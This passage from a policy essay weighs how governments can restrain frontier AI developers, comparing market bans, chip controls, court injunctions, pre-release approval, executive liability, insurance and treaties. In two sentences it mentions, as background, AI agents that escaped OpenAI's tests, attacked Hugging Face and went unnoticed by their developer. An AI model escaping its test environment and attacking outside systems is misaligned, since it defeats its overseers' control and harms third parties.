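Published weights are in one respect harder to control than Tornado Cash, because a downloaded model runs without anyone else's help and works just as well if everyone else deletes their copy. A Tornado Cash payment needs block builders to process it, and each user gets less privacy when others leave.

Large models are easier to control than earlier software because of the hardware they need. The encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary personal computer. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download it in about 16 hours, but running it quickly takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most people will rent access from a cloud provider, and a state can order that provider to stop offering the model.

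The barrier posed by hardware costs weakens over time. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that AI hardware costs were falling by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a $300,000 server would cost about $50,000 after five years. The index also found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from smaller models that matched older, larger ones. Hardware costs therefore restrict access to a particular model for longer than they restrict access to its capabilities. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family included small models with official instructions and compressed versions for running them locally.

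Model hosting is also more concentrated than film piracy was when British courts had to block 53 sites. Few sites can afford to serve such large files to the public for free, and most downloaders know only one or two of them. But the best-known alternative to Hugging Face is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China. If American and European authorities acted only against Hugging Face, users might go elsewhere, as they did when The Pirate Bay was blocked.

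Unlike pirated films, models also go out of date, and most users abandon one once a better one appears. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Deterring a developer's next release can therefore affect what most people use within a year or two, even though every copy of the last release survives. This benefit is lost if another developer publishes an equivalent model.

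An old model becomes less useful to hackers as companies repair the software flaws it can find. But if it can help someone make a biological weapon, that help may be just as dangerous ten years later, and the release of newer models does not remove that danger.

### What developers check before release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that by April 2026 nearly all of developers' published safety frameworks promised extra safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also reports that governments have mostly required companies to disclose their practices and have rarely prescribed specific tests.

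Developers test for misuse mainly by running automated tests, asking experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, and comparing how well people do a task with and without it. The results depend on what kind of attacker the developers assume. A test that assumes a lone amateur with a laptop is little use for judging the risk from a group that can rent dozens of AI chips. A paper written as a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes that developers state in advance what they assume about an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

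Even extensive tests may not settle whether a model is safe to publish. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Opus 4.6 is closed, so Anthropic could release it and keep watching for misuse. An open developer with the same result would have to withhold the weights or accept the risk permanently. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already public.

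Developers also disagree about how much checking a model needs before release. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for open release, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the models against its own safety framework, although it had not promised in that framework to publish one.

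Penalties have a limited effect under a law like California's SB 53, which punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the framework sets no clear limit on open release, the developer can publish a dangerous model without breaking it. A law that required specific tests before any release of weights would let the regulator check compliance while the developer still had the only copy.

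## Sanctions and controls that do not depend on the developer staying

To collect a fine, a state has to bring the developer to court and find its money. A state can also cut a developer off from something it needs, such as customers or chips, and this can work even if the developer has left the country or was never there. Or it can act before release, while the developer still has the only copy of its model.

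### Losing access to a market

A government can ban a product without collecting anything from the developer, but it needs the cooperation of the companies between the developer and its customers, mainly app stores, cloud providers and payment firms. These companies usually have offices and assets within the government's reach.

The United States tried this with the video app TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving it risked a penalty of $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users. Faced with this threat, Apple and Google removed the app when the deadline arrived in January 2025. They restored it in February, after President Trump said he would not enforce the law while he arranged a sale.

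A developer that makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU would lose revenue worth five times the AI Act's maximum fine if it were excluded from the EU for a year, although it would also save the cost of serving those customers.

But the threat of losing a market deters a developer only to the extent that the developer earns money there. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in a country that bans violators for a year, and would have a one-in-four chance of being caught. Its expected loss from breaking the rule is $500 million. If compliance costs less than that, it obeys. Otherwise it breaks the rule and stays until the country expels it. DeepSeek had little revenue in Italy, so it had almost nothing to lose when Italy acted against it.

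Relocating does not help a developer avoid a ban on its product. Open release helps somewhat, because other companies can host the model and people can run copies at home. The government would then have to ban the model as well as the developer's own service.

### Chips and cloud computing

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American sanctions on Iran and agreed to pay about $890 million. It had promised to discipline the employees responsible, but it paid them their bonuses instead. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay another $1 billion, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban in July.

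Losing its suppliers changed ZTE far more than its first fine had. Frontier developers also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States can restrict foreign products made with American technology, so its controls can affect a developer with no American office. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but that the ban on advanced chips was.

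A control deters violations only if a developer can avoid it by obeying the rules. If the United States denies advanced chips to every Chinese developer, none of them can earn access by testing its models more carefully. The control may slow them down, but it gives them no reason to follow a safety rule.

Each use of the power to cut a company off from its suppliers also encourages other companies to find new ones. After the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

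A cloud provider can close a developer's account within minutes, while chips the developer already owns keep working for years. But the provider has to know who its customer is, and a developer can rent through another company. The Commerce Department's power over remote use is also uncertain, as the dispute over its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. If a developer releases a model openly, chip and cloud controls can slow the next training run and make the largest models harder to run at scale, but they do little to stop people from running a small model on a laptop.

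### Court orders that block a model

A judge can issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop doing something. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can then fine it for each day it disobeys or jail the managers responsible.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up a working group to propose stronger AI safety laws. Anthropic wrote to him on 15 October that courts should be able to block models that pose a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a judge to halt a model's release, internal use or further development, as Stanciuc explains in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts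 should be able to block* (2026). The power over internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own tests.

The letter also deals with evaluators who are lenient because they want the developer to hire them again. Developers would pay into a state-run fund, and the state would rate the evaluators and could assign them by lottery or rotation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). Evaluators would have about as much access as a bank gives its outside auditors.

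In its own letter of 20 October, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders against risky models. Anthropic was less supportive of shutdown controls. CNA reports that the company opposed requiring "kill switches" for whole models. Infobae reports that Anthropic thought every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but that a law requiring only this would give false reassurance. Anthropic preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

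Courts can already take narrow steps quickly. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked, days after a woman sued because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on the company. A judge would need much more evidence to block a model with hundreds of millions of users.

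Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and filed a motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requested orders, including a ban on developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Others would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety.

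The motion argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to this. Sam Altman and other technology leaders had called for slower development, and the motion says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (The Next Web's *Stop calling it safe* (2026)). It also quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026)). If courts treat such warnings as admissions, people at AI companies will have a reason to stop giving them.

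A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win, the harm would be irreparable, money could not make up for it, and the order would serve the public. Florida's best argument may be irreparable harm, since nobody can undo a catastrophe. The state might find it harder to show that a Florida court should supervise research in San Francisco. In a separate Hawaii case about irreversible AI risk, OpenAI argued that politicians, not judges, should decide such questions, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

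Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November, seven weeks after Uthmeier filed it. A developer could release a model in that time. A court order works best on a closed model whose developer has staff and assets nearby. It can stop an open release only if the state learns of the plan in time, so a law would probably have to require advance notice.

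### Approval before release

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell asked when a state should set safety rules in advance and when it should let victims sue after harm occurs. Lawsuits have an advantage because companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, and because courts have to act only once there has been harm. Rules set in advance are better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued.

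Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, but both arguments for acting in advance also apply to them. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm. A test that catches four in five dangerous models would cost $100 million, including the cost of the delay. The test would prevent $400 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing.

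A developer that could pay for all the harm would run the test voluntarily, because it would save $400 million in expected damages. A developer with $1 billion would save only $40 million, so it would skip the test. A state that requires approval can block the model's release until the developer has run the test.

On the same numbers, a release that nobody can undo needs more checking. If the developer keeps the model closed and can shut it down after a tenth of the harm, the test prevents only $40 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. If the developer publishes the weights and cannot stop the harm, the test prevents $400 million, four times its cost. A regulator could therefore reasonably require approval to release a model openly but let the same company sell it as a closed service without approval.

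Regulators in the United States and Europe already approve medicines and passenger aircraft before companies can sell them. If they required the same for AI models, a developer that relocated would still need approval to sell its model there. A developer that published weights from abroad could ignore the requirement, though a hosting site in their jurisdiction might have to refuse the file. American courts might also treat requiring approval to publish weights as censorship, as two judges did when the government required approval to publish Daniel Bernstein's encryption program. Approval before sale would not prevent accidents during testing unless the requirement also covered internal use.

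### Personal liability for executives

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. It was the first state lawsuit against both him and the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Texas later sued both, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

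Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Companies often pay their executives' legal costs and sometimes their damages, so a financial penalty may cost an executive little unless the law forbids such payments. But nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence. Since 2002, American executives who knowingly certify false company accounts have risked up to ten years in prison. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify a model's safety tests.

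The product manager in the earlier example might risk the shareholders' money to ship a model on time, but not several years in prison. Uthmeier also wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime. A company can't go to prison, so those penalties would mostly resemble larger fines unless they also covered managers.

Moving the company does not protect an executive who stays behind or can be extradited. An executive in a country that refuses extradition risks arrest only when travelling, although Binance's founder chose to come to the United States and plead guilty. Personal liability can deter an open release, because the person who approved it can still be identified afterwards. But if a law punishes only executives who knew about a danger, it gives them a reason not to find out. Requiring them to have models tested and to read the results would reduce that problem.

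### Insurance and minimum assets

A state can also make a developer show in advance that it could pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways to do this. A minimum asset requirement bars anyone with too little money from a dangerous activity. Compulsory insurance lets them take part if they buy enough cover to make up the difference.

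In his model, someone with assets y chooses an amount of care, x, to make

x + p(x)y

as small as possible. Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If the accident would do more harm than y, the person takes too little care. An asset requirement keeps out those with the least money, who would also be the least careful, but does not make the others any more careful. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because a higher one would exclude too many people whose activity is worth its risk.

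Compulsory insurance does better if insurers can observe how much care people take. Someone with $100,000 who might cause a $1 million accident gains only $100 by cutting the chance by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution also reduces the premium by $500. In the model, people required to have assets and insurance totalling z take as much care as if they had z in assets.

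Insurance can make policyholders less careful if insurers cannot observe how careful they are, because the insurer pays part of what they would otherwise lose. Even if an accident would bankrupt them anyway, paying the premium leaves them with less to lose.

One of Shavell's examples, restated here in millions of dollars, shows that even a small insurance premium can lead a company to stop taking care. A company with $50 million could cause $100 million of harm. Spending $2.49 million on care would cut the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent. This saves the company $2.5 million in expected losses, so it takes care. If it must instead buy enough insurance to bring its total to about $87 million, the amount needed to keep out poorer and more careless companies, the premium is at least $3.66 million. The company then has at most $46.34 million of its own left to lose, so care saves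 it less than $2.32 million and it stops taking care. A simple requirement to own $50 million would have worked better.

An insurer would find it hard to tell how careful a frontier laboratory is, since even OpenAI says it did not notice its own agents' attack. Evaluators with the access Anthropic proposes could give insurers better information. A developer that releases a model openly takes most of its precautions before it publishes the weights, so an insurer could inspect its tests. But the insurer would have to set a premium for copies that might cause harm years later.

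Shavell's basic model describes individuals. Companies can often borrow against future profits to pay premiums, so he favours full cover for companies if insurers can observe how careful they are. He is more doubtful about insurance requirements when the only victims are a company's customers, because they can refuse to buy a product they consider risky. However, the victims of a cyberattack on a power grid may never have used the AI model involved.

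Private insurers may not be able to cover the largest disasters. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each site and share losses above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would have few members, but they would have a reason to watch each other, because one member's mistake would cost its competitors money.

A deposit can make it easier to collect a penalty from a developer that might disappear. In the earlier example, France had a 33 per cent chance of collecting €20 million from a developer in Shenzhen. If the developer had already deposited that money in a French bank, France would not have to persuade a foreign court or search for assets, and its chance would rise to 51 per cent. But a developer that intends to ignore French law will not pay the deposit either, so France would still need a way to keep its product out of the country.

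### Agreements between states

In 2025, technology companies warned California politicians that strict AI rules would drive them out of the state. Activists said the warnings weakened several bills, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed one that would have restricted chatbots for children, though he said he did so because it might stop minors from using AI tools at all. The companies' threat would have been weaker if other states had planned the same rules.

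An agreement between countries can also keep a rule in force when a developer relocates. The leading developer in the earlier example could leave for $3 billion, so no fine could make it follow a rule that cost $4 billion. If every likely destination had the same rule, the developer would spend $3 billion to move and still have to comply. A shared rule also makes market withdrawal more expensive, because the developer has to give up several markets at once.

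Which countries have to join depends on the rule. An agreement on careful testing needs the countries where the testing happens. An agreement to exclude violators from markets needs the countries with the largest markets, and one to cut off their chip supply needs at least the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands, the agreement also needs every country with a developer that could soon publish an equivalent model, currently including China.

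But each country can gain by not enforcing a shared rule. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one's enforcement costs it $300 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm in every one of the ten. If all ten enforce the rule, each spends $300 million and avoids $1 billion of harm. A country that drops out saves $300 million and suffers only $100 million more harm, so it comes out $200 million ahead. If a developer then moves there and pays $500 million in taxes, the country gains $700 million. To keep it from dropping out, the others would have to threaten to withhold something worth more than that, such as access to chips or markets.

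Under the global minimum tax on large companies, if one country taxes a company at less than 15 per cent, other countries where it operates can collect the difference, so the low-tax country gains less by staying out of the agreement. Regulators could similarly apply their own safety rules to any developer whose home country has none. But a powerful country can greatly weaken such a system. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the tax's main rules.

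In September 2026 the United States announced an AI incident channel and a series of talks with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could help the two governments work out who was responsible for an attack by AI agents, but it does not penalize a developer for relocating or releasing a model openly. The two countries would need a common rule to do that, and some way for each to check that the other was enforcing it.

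### Objections and replies

Tests can block safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the example above, 95 per cent of models are safe. If the test wrongly blocks one in ten of those, and each would have been worth $5 billion to its users, the expected loss is $475 million, which is more than the $400 million of harm the test prevents. Regulators can reduce this loss by reserving full blocks for extreme risks. According to Infobae, a draft federal bill from Anthropic would allow a full block only if a model might kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

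Critics also suspect that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups. Thresholds reduce paperwork for small companies, but an asset requirement excludes companies with too little money by design.

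Requiring insurance can exclude fewer worthwhile companies than requiring a minimum level of assets. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. It is worth $15 million to a third of companies and $5 million to the rest, and only the first group should take part. An asset requirement has to be $50 million to keep the second group out, but it also excludes companies in the first group with fewer assets. Full insurance costs $10 million, which keeps out the second group and admits any company in the first group that can pay the premium. This works because, in the example, taking care does not change the risk.

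Officials can also use these powers against companies they dislike or spare those they favor. During trade talks with China, Trump asked for ZTE's ban to be relaxed, and Anthropic received its June 2026 order by letter, without a hearing. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) notes that Florida's motion targets only OpenAI and would leave Claude, Gemini, Grok and open-weight models untouched. OpenAI has said it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

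Requiring a judge's approval would limit this kind of abuse, but the state might lose time it needs. Anthropic's proposal would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. A Senate proposal that stalled in September would let the government block certain models first and the company challenge the decision in court afterward. Going to court first seems better for a closed model, because the state can still stop the model later. A short block followed by a quick hearing makes more sense for an open release, because a ruling after the upload would come too late.

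Approval rules could also deprive people of useful open models, such as the one Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. A rule that covered only models more capable than those already public would preserve most of these benefits. Regulators could give hospitals and security teams early access to a model while deciding whether to approve its release. But if regulators refused permission permanently, those users would lose a model that a closed service might not replace, and some would turn to foreign models that no regulator had checked.

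### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Relocation | Market withdrawal | Operation from abroad | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of market access | Works if the developer still wants the customers | Adds nothing, because the developer has already left | Works if the developer earns much there | Weak, because others can host the model |
| Chip and cloud controls | Strong while few countries control supply | Still work | Strong, unless the developer has other suppliers | Slow the next model and large-scale use, but not small copies |
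| Court order | Works on staff and assets left behind | Can still cover development | Weak without local staff or assets | Works only before release |
| Approval before release | Still applies to sales in the country | Avoided, unless it covers development | Applies to sales, but hard to enforce on downloads | Strong if the developer or host is within reach |
| Executive liability | Works if the state can arrest or extradite the executive | Works for earlier violations | Weak unless executives travel | Can deter the release, but cannot recall copies |
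| Insurance or deposit | Works if the money stays behind | Covers earlier harm | Works if the state can exclude uninsured products | Covers later harm up to a limit, if arranged before release |
| Agreement between states | Makes moving less useful | Makes the developer give up more markets | Gives more states power over the developer | Needs every country that could soon produce an equivalent model |
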